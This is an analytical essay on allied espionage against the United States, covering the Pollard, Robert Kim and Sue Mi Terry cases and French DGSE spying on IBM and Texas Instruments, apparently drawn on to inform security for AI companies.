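Israel was already receiving a great deal of American intelligence. The two governments had formal exchange agreements, and Pollard had attended joint conferences where officials traded information. Before sharing anything, American officials considered whether Israel needed it and could protect it, whether its release fitted American policy, and what the United States would get in return. They then usually cut passages that would reveal a source or a method. Weinberger told the court that, to the best of his knowledge, the United States had not cleared any of the publications Pollard gave Israel for release in full. His statement does not show how much of their content Israel had already received in edited form.

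Pollard believed that his colleagues gave Israel less than the agreements required. He claimed that at a conference in 1982 the American delegates held back information they could have released. He also said a supervisor had told him to give the Israelis enough information about a new Soviet weapon to make them "paranoid", but not enough to work out a defence. His lawyers wrote that when he protested that the Navy was withholding information on Soviet chemical weapons, someone replied that Jews were too sensitive about gas because of the Second World War.

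Pollard's best example of a harmful gap in shared intelligence concerns a truck bomb. The CIA had warned Israel of a terrorist attack in the coming week but had given no details. Pollard said he found out that the attackers would use a truck with stolen French diplomatic plates, and that his warning allowed the Israelis to stop them. If this is accurate, an American decision to leave out a detail could have cost Israeli lives. But no one else has publicly confirmed the story.

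Prosecutors replied in the U.S. Attorney for the District of Columbia's *Government's Reply to Defendant's Sentencing Memorandum* that presidents of both parties had for forty years limited what Israel received. They added that Pollard had seen the full list of documents he compromised and had not named one that the United States had wrongly withheld. Part of this passage is still classified, so its exact terms are uncertain. The second point is still strong, because Pollard had every reason to give an example.

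The United States shared secrets more freely with some other allies than with Israel. Pollard had given a classified document about New Zealand to Peter Mole, an Australian naval officer posted to the United States as a liaison. Pollard said his superiors had ordered him to show Mole whatever he asked for, even documents marked as closed to foreigners, because they counted Mole as an American employee. Prosecutors replied that Pollard had until then always described this disclosure as unauthorised. According to his lawyers, however, investigators spent a long session with him on the risk of giving British, Canadian and Australian liaison officers such free access. The Navy had admitted Mole to its own offices, where Israel had no comparable place.

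### Would more sharing have been enough?

Much of what Israel wanted was the kind of intelligence that allies share, such as the daily summaries. Pollard began bringing these without being asked, and the Israelis found them so useful that Yagur once scolded him for missing a day. If Washington had supplied more of this material, with fewer cuts, Israel would have had less to gain from Pollard. He might also never have offered to spy, since his anger at the cuts was one of his reasons.

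Israel also asked for material that the United States would have withheld under almost any sharing agreement. The United States could have told Israel what Soviet advisers in Damascus were saying without handing over an NSA manual that revealed some of its own methods. It would never have named its informants in Israel. In the summer of 1985 Yagur asked for everything available on the headquarters of the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) outside Tunis, and on Tunisian and Libyan air defences. Israeli aircraft bombed the headquarters on 1 October. The United States was friendly with Tunisia and could hardly have supplied such intelligence for an attack without becoming a party to it.

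Weinberger explained that the United States gave some of its most sensitive intelligence only to allies who provided equally valuable information in exchange. A spy let Israel get that intelligence without giving anything back. Generous sharing does not remove this motive if the ally must still provide something in return.

Pollard's documents also let the Israelis see what American analysts really thought. On his own initiative, he gave them a Defense Intelligence Agency study that found Syria had a less than even chance of retaking the Golan Heights in a surprise attack. He said that another assessment, whose origin the CIA has blacked out, had Syrian forces reaching Haifa in 72 hours. A government whose survival may depend on such judgements has reason to want the originals rather than versions edited for foreigners. Sharing more intelligence does little to reduce that incentive to spy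 if the recipient suspects that the sender has chosen what to share.

The CIA traced Israel's interest to more than American refusals to share intelligence. After the costly war in Lebanon in 1982, Israeli officials worried about their country's economic troubles and Syria's Soviet-backed military build-up. The agency also wrote that Israel's services had a strong interest in political, economic and scientific intelligence about the United States itself. Eitan wanted a permanent source, and his offer of ten years' pay fits these broader interests better than a need to fill particular gaps.

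The American refusal to share intelligence therefore explains Pollard's conduct better than Israel's. It gave him a grievance and made the documents he could reach more valuable to LAKAM, but Israel also wanted things that no ally would have given it. Pollard thought the withheld intelligence was vital to Israel's security, whereas the American intelligence agencies collectively judged, according to the CIA's assessment, that Israel would readily win the next war without what he stole. Nobody has published LAKAM's deliberations, so we can only guess what Eitan would have done with a better sharing agreement. The evidence suggests that he would still have accepted Pollard's offer, but might have asked him for less.

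### Was it a rogue operation?

The Israeli government said that Eitan's bureau had acted on its own. An Israeli investigation, which the CIA described as "legally toothless", was completed in May 1987. It did not find that cabinet ministers were complicit, but it criticised several, including the prime minister and the defence minister, for failing to discover and stop the operation.

Pollard insisted that the Israeli government must have known about the operation. Yagur had told him at least twice that intelligence he supplied had reached "the highest levels of the Israeli Government", and had passed on thanks from those levels after the Tunis raid. But a handler has an obvious reason to flatter an agent, and prosecutors pointed out that Pollard's knowledge of high-level Israeli policy was second or third hand. Richelson cites a CIA analyst who reviewed an early Israeli book on the case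 and thought its most important contribution was to refute the claim that the mission was rogue.

The two positions differ less than they seem to. LAKAM was a government bureau whose officers worked from a consulate and an embassy, and Pollard said Israel's armed forces used the material he supplied to plan a raid. Israel later gave Sella command of an airbase, until American pressure forced him out. In 1998, while trying to get Pollard released, Israel publicly acknowledged that he had been LAKAM's agent. It remains unclear whether ministers approved the recruitment of an American official or knew where the documents came from. An ally's ministers may therefore be sincere when they promise not to spy, even if one of their agencies is spying.

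### The harm, and the defence's reply

Weinberger argued that giving secrets to a friendly country may do as much damage as giving them to a hostile one. Once a document leaves American control, nobody can enforce the rules for protecting it, and the new owner will probably use it for purposes the United States never intended. A large collection also shows a foreign government how much the United States knows and what it doesn't.

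He then described more specific harms, though most of his examples are still classified. The United States had lost bargaining power because Israel had obtained for nothing what Washington might have traded. He also feared that the information could endanger American troops if others exploited it. Finally, Israeli analysts could use the reports to work out the sources and methods behind them. The CIA agreed about the sources, and described such analysis as routine for a counterintelligence service. Richelson points out that the United States was also collecting intelligence on Israel, so Israel could use the documents to block that collection.

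Weinberger's staff drafted the declaration with Pollard's sentence in mind. The Pentagon's general counsel told Weinberger that a shorter version might lead the judge to assume that disclosures to an ally "have really done little to harm the United States". The declaration should therefore be read as an argument for a severe sentence, though that does not make its contents false.

Pollard's lawyers replied that the government had described only what "may have" or "could have" happened. They said that fifteen months after the arrest, the government had not pointed to a lost agent, replaced equipment or a changed code, or shown that Israel was bargaining harder over intelligence. They argued that Israel would have carried out the Tunis raid anyway, and that better information had probably saved Tunisian lives. They also thought Israel had strong reason to guard the documents, because its enemies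 would change their defences if they learned what it knew.

The U.S. Attorney for the District of Columbia replied that Pollard had not identified what he took until after his plea in June 1986, and that a full assessment would take years. Prosecutors answered the claim that Israel was a careful ally by pointing out that it had just run a large spying operation against the United States.

Both sides had a point. The defence was right to distinguish the risk of damage from actual damage, and the government has never published evidence that it lost a particular source because of Pollard. But such damage can stay hidden for a long time, because a government rarely learns why a source has stopped producing and would want to keep the reason secret if it did. The public record does establish that the United States lost control of an enormous quantity of intelligence. It also supports the claim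 that Israel used some of it in the attack near Tunis, though the evidence for this is Pollard's own word. The CIA also reported that some Arab governments had begun to question whether Washington was even-handed in the Middle East.

The claim that the material reached Moscow is much weaker. None of the declassified documents shows that any of it did. A Soviet spy inside Israeli intelligence could have passed the documents on, and Richelson notes that Soviet agents had penetrated the services of other American allies. The CIA listed exposure to third countries among its concerns. Pollard's lawyers, who had read the classified declaration, said that its only reference to the Soviet Union in this connection was to the danger of such a spy.

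### The warning signs

The CIA found that many incidents should have worried the Navy before Pollard met Sella. At Stanford University, he had told fellow students that he worked for Mossad. In 1978, the CIA turned him down for a graduate fellowship after he admitted recent, extensive marijuana use. The Navy hired him the following year, and more warning signs followed.

| When | What happened | What the Navy did |
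|---|---|---|
| 1979 | Pollard falsely claimed a "provisional" master's degree | Gave him access to compartments eight days before completing his background check |
| Early 1980 | He invented family and professional ties to South Africa, and disclosed secrets to its defence attaché without permission | Withdrew his access in April, but restored it in May when he moved to an office that did not yet know the story |
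| August 1980 | A psychologist called him manipulative and recommended non-sensitive work | Suspended his top secret clearance, then restored his access in 1982 after a psychiatrist judged him no security risk |
| 1982 | He did not get the treatment that the psychiatrist had recommended | Ordered close monitoring, but the quarterly reports stopped after October |
| Late 1983 | An anonymous caller reported that he had been in an altercation in a bar and had identified himself as an intelligence analyst | Had his department head counsel him |
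| Mid-1984 | A credit union reported that he was behind on about $4,000 of debt | Took no action that anyone recorded |
| August–October 1984 | He applied to the Naval Investigative Service and left out his work before October 1981 | Hired him, although the same service had investigated him in 1980 |
| Early autumn 1985 | He arrived late for an interview and said the Irish Republican Army had kidnapped his wife | Rejected him for that post and left him in his own |

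Most of these incidents showed that Pollard was unreliable, but not that he would spy for Israel. The psychologist who examined him in 1980 thought he was at high risk of letting secrets slip, but did not expect espionage. His supervisors also valued his work. He rose five grades in six years, and several of his performance reviews were outstanding.

The Navy's worst failure was not passing on what it knew about Pollard, so each new office saw an able analyst with an incomplete file. His final post came with a courier card, which let him carry classified papers out of Defense Department buildings without being questioned. His lawyers said that analysts worked on an honour system and that his superiors expected him to keep up with the Middle East. A desk covered with papers about Syria would therefore have looked less strange at the time than it did later.

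The United States was also not watching closely for Israeli spies. Israel was not on the Attorney General's list of countries that received special counterintelligence attention, and the CIA wanted that changed. The CIA also thought the case showed the value of the polygraph as a deterrent, since Eitan was ready to lose Pollard as a source rather than have him take the test.

### The life sentence and the release

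Pollard pleaded guilty on 5 June 1986 to conspiracy to commit espionage. In return for his cooperation, prosecutors agreed to ask for a substantial prison term but not for life. The bargain did not bind the judge, Aubrey Robinson, who sentenced him to life on 4 March 1987. Anne Pollard received two concurrent five-year terms for lesser offences.

People have disagreed ever since about what influenced the judge's sentence. Under the agreement, Pollard needed approval from the Director of Naval Intelligence before he published anything about the case. He gave Wolf Blitzer of the Jerusalem Post a prison interview in November 1986 and another in January. In February, Blitzer described categories of intelligence that Pollard had given to Israel in a Washington Post article. Pollard at first denied helping with the article, but when faced with a polygraph test, he admitted confirming classified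 details and describing Weinberger's secret declaration. Anne Pollard appeared on the television programme *60 Minutes* three days before the sentencing.

Hoffman's *CIA: Pollard's life sentence due to 'Post' interview*, published in the Jerusalem Post after the 2012 release, attributed the sentence to this breach, and The Forward's *CIA Said Jonathan Pollard Cooperated* gave a similar account. Both go further than the CIA, which wrote that the seriousness of the crime was "probably" the chief factor and that the judge "likely" also considered the breach. The CIA was guessing too, since it could not know the judge's reasoning. Pollard's later lawyers told Hoffman that Pollard had believed the interviews were approved, and that no reporter could have brought a tape recorder and a camera into the prison without the government's permission.

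The other possible explanation is Weinberger's intervention. The day before the sentencing, he signed the *Supplemental Declaration of Caspar W Weinberger Secretary of Defense*, in which he wrote that he found it difficult to "conceive of a greater harm to national security". He also wrote of "treason", though Pollard had not been charged with it, and asked for a sentence that would last until the secrets Pollard still remembered had lost their value. Pollard later argued, in a court filing published by Jewish Law, that this amounted to asking for a life sentence, which breached the plea bargain, and that his lawyer should have objected. Weinberger said the court had asked for his assessment. The Harvard law professor Alan Dershowitz told the Jewish Journal that a judge who solicits such a memorandum and uses it in this way "raises fundamental questions".

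Israeli leaders asked successive US presidents to free Pollard, beginning with Yitzhak Rabin's appeal to Bill Clinton in 1993. American intelligence officials opposed his release, and George Tenet, as director of the CIA, threatened to resign over it. Lawrence Korb, an assistant secretary of defence at the time of the arrest, took Pollard's side and told Hoffman that the released assessment confirmed that Pollard had passed on information about Arab countries, not the United States.

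Pollard left prison on parole on 20 November 2015, after 30 years. He had to wear an electronic monitor, keep to a curfew and stay in the United States, and any employer had to install government monitoring software on its computers. The restrictions ended in November 2020, when he was 66.

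## South Korea and Robert Kim: who began it, and could screening have caught it?

Robert Kim gave American military secrets to South Korea's naval attaché in Washington in 1996. Most of what the public knows about the case comes from newspaper reports, published at the time, of an FBI affidavit, the transcript of a secretly filmed meeting and statements in court. It is fairly clear what Kim did, but not why he did it or whose idea it was.

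### The path to the arrest

Kim was born in Seoul and moved to the United States as an adult in 1966. He became an American citizen in 1974, and the Navy hired him as a civilian four years later. By the mid-1990s he was a computer specialist at the Office of Naval Intelligence in Suitland, Maryland, where he supported a system that monitored ship traffic worldwide. He had a top secret clearance. He could read finished assessments based on intercepted communications, according to *Korean Spy Case Takes More Serious Turn* (Johnston, 1996), a New York Times report that a site campaigning for Pollard later reprinted.

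Kim met his handler through his Navy job. In *Treasonous Tides*, a history of espionage against the Navy written by one of its counterintelligence analysts, Ruder (2025) writes that in November 1995 Kim's office assigned him to translate at a meeting where the United States and South Korea exchanged information. He met the attaché, Captain Baek Dong-il, there. On 24 January 1996 Kim wrote a letter offering his services to Baek and another South Korean official. FBI agents found a copy when they searched his computer in May.

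On 20 March Kim met Baek and three other South Korean officials at a hotel in Arlington, Virginia, while the FBI secretly filmed them. They talked mostly about a classified command system that linked ships to satellites. Kim said he was close to retirement and asked for help finding work afterwards, perhaps in South Korea's anti-drug agencies. He offered to meet those agencies and find out what intelligence they needed, so he could collect it before he left the Navy.

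The Virginian-Pilot (1996) summarised the FBI's account of how Kim worked. He searched the naval intelligence computer system for secret and top secret documents, removed their classification markings, printed them and put the copies in manila envelopes for Baek. A hidden camera in his office filmed him doing it. On 10 May agents listening to Kim's telephone calls heard Baek confirm that he had received "it", apparently a packet of documents. The two men took few precautions. They spoke often by telephone and played golf together, and Kim suggested handing over documents at the church where he was an elder.

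The FBI and naval investigators arrested Kim on 24 September 1996 at a South Korean Armed Forces Day reception at Fort Myer, a military post outside Washington. Ruder writes that they had to rush the arrest because word of the plan had reached senior Navy leaders too early.

Accounts differ on how long the FBI had been watching Kim. The Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Analyst Admits Spying for S. Korea in Plea Bargain* put it at four months, but the film of the March meeting shows it was at least six. Ruder thinks investigators monitored Kim almost from the start of his relationship with Baek. If so, they were already gathering evidence during most of the deliveries.

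### From fifty documents to seven

Prosecutors first charged Kim under a law with a maximum sentence of ten years. *FBI* (1996), an Associated Press story in The Roanoke Times, reported the allegation that he had passed at least 50 intelligence documents in five months; officials told Johnston the number was nearly 50. A week after the arrest, prosecutors said they would charge him with espionage, which could mean life in prison, and the indictment included that charge. The judge, Leonie Brinkema, called the evidence "overwhelming" and refused bail.

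In May 1997 Kim pleaded guilty to a single count of conspiracy, which brought the maximum sentence back down to ten years. The case now concerned seven documents that he had given Baek or tried to give him. Deseret News reported that he admitted passing secret Pentagon and State Department papers, including reports on North Korea, South Korea and China, and descriptions of the ship-tracking system.

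According to the Los Angeles Times, the Justice Department accepted the lesser charge because it had no evidence that anyone had paid Kim. The offence does not require payment, since the Supreme Court ruled in *Gorin* (1941) that intent to benefit a foreign nation is enough. But a life sentence is less obviously appropriate for an unpaid helper of an ally than for someone who sells secrets to Moscow, as two Americans who pleaded guilty that same year had done. The harm also seemed limited. A Pentagon official said soon after the arrest that the loss was serious but would not bring down national security, and the court records later gave a similar impression. A guilty plea also spared the government a trial where it might have had to discuss secret papers before a jury, though no official gave that as a reason.

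The FBI estimated that Kim had passed fifty documents in all, and his plea bargain covered seven. The smaller number does not correct the larger one, because prosecutors need only enough documents to prove the crime. Nobody has publicly explained what became of the other forty or so, and Kim may well have passed them too.

In July Brinkema sentenced Kim to nine years, the term prosecutors had requested and one year less than the maximum. She received 30 to 40 letters urging leniency but ruled that his community service did not justify a shorter term. She called his plan to use the church "horrible hypocrisy". Pollard, who sold Israel more than 800 classified publications, had received a life sentence. Kim left prison in 2004 after about seven years, and when his probation ended the following year he flew to South Korea. VOA Korea reported that supporters there gave him a hero's welcome.

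### Patriotism or a retirement plan

Kim always said he had wanted to help the country where he was born and his parents still lived. "I crossed a line I was not supposed to cross," he told the court, but he denied being a spy or an agent for South Korea. His lawyers called him politically naive.

Prosecutors described Kim as preparing for retirement. The fullest report of their argument is Masters (1997), *More Unequal Justice*, a Washington Post article that the same campaign site reprinted and retitled. Kim knew from his job that South Korea was negotiating to buy a ship-tracking system from the US government. FBI wiretaps recorded him and his brother, Young Gon Kim, discussing how to "redevelop" the American system and sell it themselves for millions of dollars. Prosecutors also told the court that Kim owed $100,000 on credit cards and had a third mortgage on his house. They first raised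 the debts to argue that he might flee if he got bail, but by the sentencing they were treating them as a motive.

One of Kim's lawyers replied that the brother's company, in New Jersey, made ball bearings for South Korean tanks and had nothing to do with military computers. That makes the business plan look less realistic, but the brothers could still have had one. In Masters's account, the defence did not dispute what was on the tapes.

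The strongest evidence that Kim hoped to gain personally is the March transcript, in which he asked for a job months before he had any reason to defend himself. Ruder also concludes that he was trying to earn a job after retirement, as a computer consultant to the South Korean navy. Accounts differ on which job he wanted, which suggests that he was looking for whatever he could get. The absence of payment is weaker evidence about his motive than it first appears, because his bank records would look the same whether he gave documents away in the hope of a later job or out of love for South Korea.

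Loyalty still explains some of Kim's actions that money doesn't. He offered to help South Korea and, as far as anyone has reported, no other government. He also supplied reports on North Korea and China, which were of no use for selling a ship-tracking system, though they might have pleased a future employer. He most likely wanted both to help South Korea and to be rewarded for it, though neither side in court had much reason to say so.

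### Who made the first move?

Kim made the offer in the January letter, which suggests that he began the espionage, not Baek. At sentencing, Brinkema told Kim she could not accept that he was "the victim of someone else's activities". Kim's lawyers, however, said Baek had manipulated him, and Ruder, who has no interest in excusing Kim, also writes that Baek recruited him. In Ruder's account, Baek was frustrated by how slowly the United States shared information and saw Kim as a possible source.

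Both versions could be partly right. About two months passed between the meeting where Kim translated and the letter, and nobody has published what he and Baek said in that time. Kim may have been responding to a hint from Baek about what he needed, or he may have volunteered. The evidence is firmer about what happened next. By March Kim had already supplied some information, and Johnston reported that the officers from Seoul had apparently come to evaluate it and to help recruit him. So even if South Korea did not begin the relationship, its officers took it up quickly and tried to get more from it.

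### What Seoul knew, and what it had been refused

Someone above Baek in the South Korean military knew about Kim and wanted him to continue. An American official told Johnston that the South Korean side of the case "isn't amateur hour". Two officers flew from Seoul to Washington to meet Kim, a trip that a superior would normally have to approve. The FBI also recorded Baek telling Kim that "many cables of praise" were reaching him from headquarters. The praise is weaker evidence than the trip, because a handler might invent it to encourage an agent, as Pollard's may have done.

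It is unclear how far up the South Korean government the spying went. American officials had no evidence that it extended beyond the navy, and they did not know whether civilian leaders under President Kim Young-sam had authorised it. They thought even the ambassador might have been unaware, because military attachés usually report directly to their commanders at home. South Korea recalled Baek at once, but by the time of the sentencing it had not said publicly whether senior officials had known of the spying and approved it.

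South Korea had reasons to worry about what its ally wasn't telling it. In 1994 the United States had agreed with North Korea that the North would freeze its nuclear programme in return for fuel oil and nuclear power plants. Many in Seoul feared that the Americans would negotiate secretly with the North. Donald Gregg, a former ambassador to Seoul who had also run the CIA's station there, told Johnston of "a continued residue of suspicion".

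This does not show that Washington had refused to share what Kim supplied. At the hotel, the South Koreans said they already knew about the command system but believed the United States might deny them full access to it. The ship-tracking system was for sale to them. Ruder says it is unclear whether the Navy would eventually have given South Korea the information anyway. So for some of the material, faster sharing might have removed the reason to spy.

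A government can ask an ally what it knows about a common enemy, but it can hardly expect to see the ally's private assessments of that government. More sharing would therefore not have given South Korea the classified reports on South Korea, and the same is true of Israel and reports on Israel.

### What screening could have found

When he was arrested, Kim had been a U.S. citizen for 22 years and a Navy employee for 18. His birth in Seoul was openly known, and his office used his background when it asked him to translate. The Navy would therefore have learned nothing new from a check on his origins. A rule against hiring anyone born in an allied country would have kept him out, but the Navy would also have lost him as a translator.

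His debts were a better warning sign. A review of his finances in the early 1990s might have found them, if he had them by then. But many people with clearances owe money and never spy, so the review could only have marked Kim for a closer look. Unlike Pollard, he had no known history of lies and odd behaviour. At his sentencing, one of his lawyers told the judge he had never seen a defendant with so many good works and such a strong employment record, and more than two dozen supporters packed the courtroom. A background investigator would probably have heard much the same from Kim's neighbours and fellow churchgoers.

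Screening by foreign contacts, which the legal site Just Security recommends for AI companies, would have been hard to apply to Kim because his dealings with Baek, the South Korean attaché, began as part of his Navy job. An investigator who discovered the relationship would also have found this official reason for it. The golf might have raised questions if someone had been collecting such details.

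Watching Kim's computer use would have worked better than screening him. His job was to keep a ship-monitoring system running, but he was copying secret reports on Korea and China and deleting their markings. A system that recorded who opened which files could have flagged this, however loyal he seemed. Limiting his access to what his work required would have left him less to copy.

The FBI caught Kim through his contacts with Baek. How agents first learned of those contacts is not public. They may have been watching the attaché, or someone may have tipped them off. Either would be ordinary counterintelligence work, and neither would have required judging Kim's character correctly years earlier.

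### How much one case shows about divided loyalty

Kim's case shows that a person can live in the United States for thirty years, become a citizen, pass security checks and still give secrets to the country of his birth. We can't tell from one case how often that happens, or whether his birthplace was the cause. Without his debts and approaching retirement, he might never have written the letter.

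*The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017), a study for the Defense Department, covers 209 Americans who had committed espionage or related offences since 1947. Its categories include "divided loyalties", meaning allegiance to a second country or cause as well as to the United States.

| Offenders | Number | Divided loyalties among their motives | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
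| Born in the United States | 159 | 31 | 19% |
| Naturalised citizens | 50 | 34 | 68% |

The totals combine the three periods into which Herbig divides her cases. Naturalised citizens who spied were much more likely than other spies to have a second loyalty among their motives. Yet almost half of the spies with that motive were born in the United States, and Herbig warns against attributing its recent rise to naturalised citizens alone. Pollard was one of several Americans who became attached to a country they had not grown up in. Ruder thinks Michael Schwartz may have been another. Schwartz, a Navy officer from Texas posted to Saudi Arabia, began passing secret documents to the Saudi navy in 1992, although the Saudis had not asked for them and did not pay him.

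The figures don't show how likely a naturalised citizen is to become a spy, because the study includes only people who committed offences. They are also a poor guide to spying for allies, because most of the offenders in the earlier decades spied for the Soviet Union.

Kim also differed from an allied insider because he had sworn allegiance to the United States, and the court punished him for putting another country first. A South Korean official seconded to an American project would have made no such promise and would be expected to put South Korea first.

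### Sue Mi Terry and the "sensitive country" list

Two later disputes between Washington and Seoul seem similar to the Kim case. In the first, prosecutors charged Sue Mi Terry, a former CIA analyst, in 2024 with failing to register as an agent of South Korea and conspiring to break the registration law. Korea Pro's *Sue Mi Terry deal limits scrutiny of South Korean intelligence in Washington* (2026) reported that her trial was due to begin on 27 October 2026. Two weeks before that date, the Justice Department agreed to suspend the case for a year and then drop it if she meets certain conditions, including limits on her travel and her contacts with the South Korean government. The department said only that this would best serve her interests and the country's.

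Terry admitted no wrongdoing but agreed to a statement of facts. According to ABC News' *US halts prosecution of former CIA analyst* (2026), she had given a South Korean intelligence officer her notes from an off-the-record meeting with Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, in 2022. She had also accepted designer handbags and coats worth about $9,245. The Korea Times' *US to drop S. Korea intelligence case against ex-CIA analyst* (2026) also lists 19 restaurant meals and $37,000 for a policy programme she ran.

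South Korean intelligence was still cultivating well-connected Americans long after Kim went to prison. But the conduct described in the indictment began in 2013, when Terry had left government and was working as an outside expert. Prosecutors did not charge her with espionage, and notes of a private meeting are far less sensitive than top secret documents taken from a Navy computer.

The second dispute, which involved no accused person, was over the Energy Department's decision in January 2025 to put South Korea on the lowest tier of its list of "sensitive" countries. The department, which runs the American nuclear weapons laboratories, gave no reason and said the listing brought no new limits on scientific cooperation, The Japan Times (2025) reported. The news came out after South Korea's president had briefly imposed martial law, and amid talk that the country might build nuclear weapons.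 Seoul's foreign ministry said Washington had attributed the listing to security concerns at the laboratories, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *South Korea confirms U.S. 'sensitive' listing not due to foreign policy issues* (2025). In April 2025 the two governments were still discussing South Korea's removal from the list. The Korea Times (2025) expected this to be slow, since an earlier listing had lasted from the early 1980s until 1994.

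According to Asia News Network (2025), the department gives extra consideration to people from listed countries when deciding whether to let foreign nationals in. The listing is therefore a precaution in dealing with allied insiders, not evidence that any of them spied. It would not have affected Kim, who was an American citizen.

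## France and American companies: do allies steal private technology?

Pollard and Kim took government documents, but French intelligence also targeted private companies, which now hold most of the secrets that matter for AGI. In the 1980s France's foreign intelligence service, the DGSE, recruited employees of IBM and Texas Instruments in Europe. American officials said the DGSE passed what it learned to Bull, a struggling French computer maker that was largely state-owned. Two former DGSE directors later admitted that it had spied for French industry, but they spoke mostly in general terms. The details of the IBM case come from a French magazine and from American officials, most of them unnamed.

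### A government with companies to look after

In June 1981, President François Mitterrand put Pierre Marion in charge of France's foreign intelligence service, which was renamed the DGSE the following April. Marion had almost no intelligence background, having worked for Air France and then spent ten years representing the aircraft maker Aérospatiale in North America. Guisnel (2010) writes in *Décès de Pierre Marion, premier directeur de la DGSE* that Marion committed the service to economic espionage long before the Cold War ended, and that his next two successors continued it. Marion told the American writer Peter Schweizer that in 1981, at Mitterrand's request, he had set up a branch to spy on American high-technology companies. Cohen (1992) entered Schweizer's article in the Congressional Record as part of a Senate speech, *Countering Industrial Espionage in the Post-Cold-War Era*.

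The practice was probably older than Marion's branch. Cohen also entered into the record a Time article in which American officials traced it to the late 1960s and a unit called Service 7. Nolan's *French Espionage* attributes it to Charles de Gaulle, who was president until 1969. But Nolan's chronology is unreliable, since he says Mitterrand gave the work to Service 7 in 1968, thirteen years before Mitterrand took office.

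Marion's best example was a billion-dollar contract to supply fighter jets to India. He said the DGSE compiled a secret dossier of the American and Soviet companies' offers, which negotiators for the French maker of the Mirage then used to win the contract. GAO, Congress's audit office, told a House subcommittee about this example in April 1992. According to The Seattle Times' *Boeing Called A Target Of French Spy Effort* (1993), Marion also claimed that a leak from the U.S. Federal Reserve had let France's central bank make millions by selling dollars before a devaluation.

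Marion is an imperfect witness, but he had no obvious reason to invent a policy that embarrassed his own country, and a later director confirmed it. Marion left the service in November 1982, years before the IBM operation came to light, and later wrote several angry books about the French state. Guisnel notes that in 1985 Marion said he still didn't know why Mitterrand had removed him, but by 2005 he was saying he had resigned on principle.

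Claude Silberzahn, who ran the DGSE from 1989 to 1993, told German television in January 1996 that "all secret services of the big democracies undertake economic espionage". According to *France spied on commercial rivals* (Karacs, 1996), he reasoned that the French state made the laws but was also an entrepreneur with its own companies. For decades, he said, it had regulated the market while using its intelligence service to supply those companies with information. He thought the state was right to do this. He gave no details of particular operations.

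In the early 1990s the French government owned or subsidised most of the country's aerospace and defence industry. When Aérospatiale won a contract, the public accounts therefore benefited, and helping the company looked much like any other government work. Some French people also feared that American corporations would overrun their economy. Nolan quotes Marion's summary of the policy: "while we are allies in defense matters, we are also economic competitors".

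American intelligence agencies would have found such a policy harder to run. If the CIA stole a car maker's plans, someone would have to decide whether to give them to Ford, General Motors or both. Senator Howard Metzenbaum raised this problem at an August 1993 hearing, which the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence published as *Economic Intelligence* (1994). Some American businesses wanted the help anyway. Mark Lowenthal of the Congressional Research Service told the senators that executives had once jumped up and screamed at him for arguing against it.

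Israel and South Korea had at least some grounds to complain that Washington was withholding intelligence. But a better intelligence-sharing agreement would not have removed France's commercial motive, because IBM's plans belonged to the company and the US government had no right to share them.

### IBM, Texas Instruments and Bull

The DGSE could spy on American companies in France through their French employees. *Corporate Targets* (Carley, 1991), a Wall Street Journal article, quotes the security director of an unnamed American company, who said that intelligence officers regularly visited its French employees, especially those who had served in the French military. The officers' "pitch is patriotism", the director said, and they asked about business plans and research projects. Statewatch's *France* adds that the DGSE recruited senior managers in French subsidiaries and offered graduates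 a deferment of military service if they took jobs with high-technology American firms.

An official at Texas Instruments' site near Nice, the headquarters of its European semiconductor and computer business, gave French intelligence unusually sensitive technical information. The French magazine L'Express reported that the information was passed on to Bull, and two American officials confirmed this to Carley. A U.S. official also told him that similar information had gone from IBM to Bull. GAO reported that the IBM material concerned the company's next personal computer, but GAO relied on published sources, so its report does not independently confirm the story.

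The evidence about Corning, an American maker of fibre optics, is weaker. GAO, again relying on published sources, said that a French national working for Corning in France had sold the company's trade secrets to the DGSE, which allegedly gave them to a French competitor. GAO gave no date. Carley, writing a year earlier, named Corning only as a probable target.

Schweizer dates the recruitment at IBM and other companies to between 1987 and 1989. American agents found evidence of it in late 1989. L'Express reported that the FBI waited until the French employees visited the United States and then confronted them. When some denied everything, the agents told them what information they had passed on and where they were due to meet French intelligence officers, and the employees confessed. The companies fired them.

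A joint FBI and CIA team went to Paris to tell the French government what it had found. *French spies shop for trade secrets* (Doyle, 1993) reports French officials' later account that William Webster, the head of the CIA, met Silberzahn in January 1990 and that the two services agreed to stop stealing each other's secrets, including commercial ones. L'Express exposed the affair that May, and Time's *When Friends Become Moles* reported it to American readers a week later. The best-documented French operation was therefore over before the public heard of it, although people often describe it as 1990s spying.

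Accounts differ on some points. The Christian Science Monitor's *French Riled by US Claims Of Industrial Espionage* places the spies in IBM's plants in the United States, perhaps because the FBI confronted them there. A May 1992 Newsweek article, which the hacker magazine Phrack reposted, says French agents only tried to infiltrate the companies and that Paris ignored the American protest. Bull said its management knew of no information from Texas Instruments, and repeatedly denied any part in spying on IBM.

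These recruits were more like allied insiders than Pollard or Kim were, because their own government asked them for the secrets. But their employers, not the U.S. government, had given them access, and they lived in France, where the DGSE could visit them at home. Nobody has reported how many French employees the service approached or how many refused, so we can't tell from this case how likely any one of them was to agree.

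### Did Bull gain anything?

Nobody has published evidence that Bull built a product or won a customer because of the stolen material. Its legal efforts to get American technology suggest that it still lacked much of what it needed. In 1989 it agreed to pay $496 million for the computer business of Zenith, an American company. Tech Monitor reported that Bull later looked for a chip supplier because the chips it was using could not power large commercial machines as fast as its own mainframes. Bull approached IBM, Hewlett-Packard and Digital Equipment, so it evidently could not make comparable chips itself, despite whatever it had learned of IBM's plans.

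Bull might have done even worse without the spying. Some of the material concerned marketing, and a company can use a rival's prices to keep a customer without outsiders noticing. Robert Courtney, a former IBM security official, told Time that French intelligence had also been intercepting IBM's transatlantic communications for years and giving the results to Bull.

IBM's own estimates of its losses don't separate France's share from that of Japan or the other culprits. One of its vice-presidents spoke of billions of dollars, while Newsweek reported $1 billion from economic espionage and software piracy together. IBM gave Newsweek no specifics.

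The Indian fighter contract, if Marion described it accurately, is a better example of a gain. A company can use a rival's price immediately, without manufacturing anything, while stolen technology takes time and skill to turn into a product, and the original may be outdated by then. Thomas Faught, a former assistant secretary of the Navy, told the Senate committee about a foreign missile containing a copied American chip. The copy was so exact that it included the American producer's initials, but the design was two or three generations old. In a 1997 law review article, *The Federal Government's War on Economic Espionage*, Tucker writes that foreign services steal prices, customer lists and marketing plans more often than advanced technology.

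### Hotel rooms, rubbish bags and airline seats

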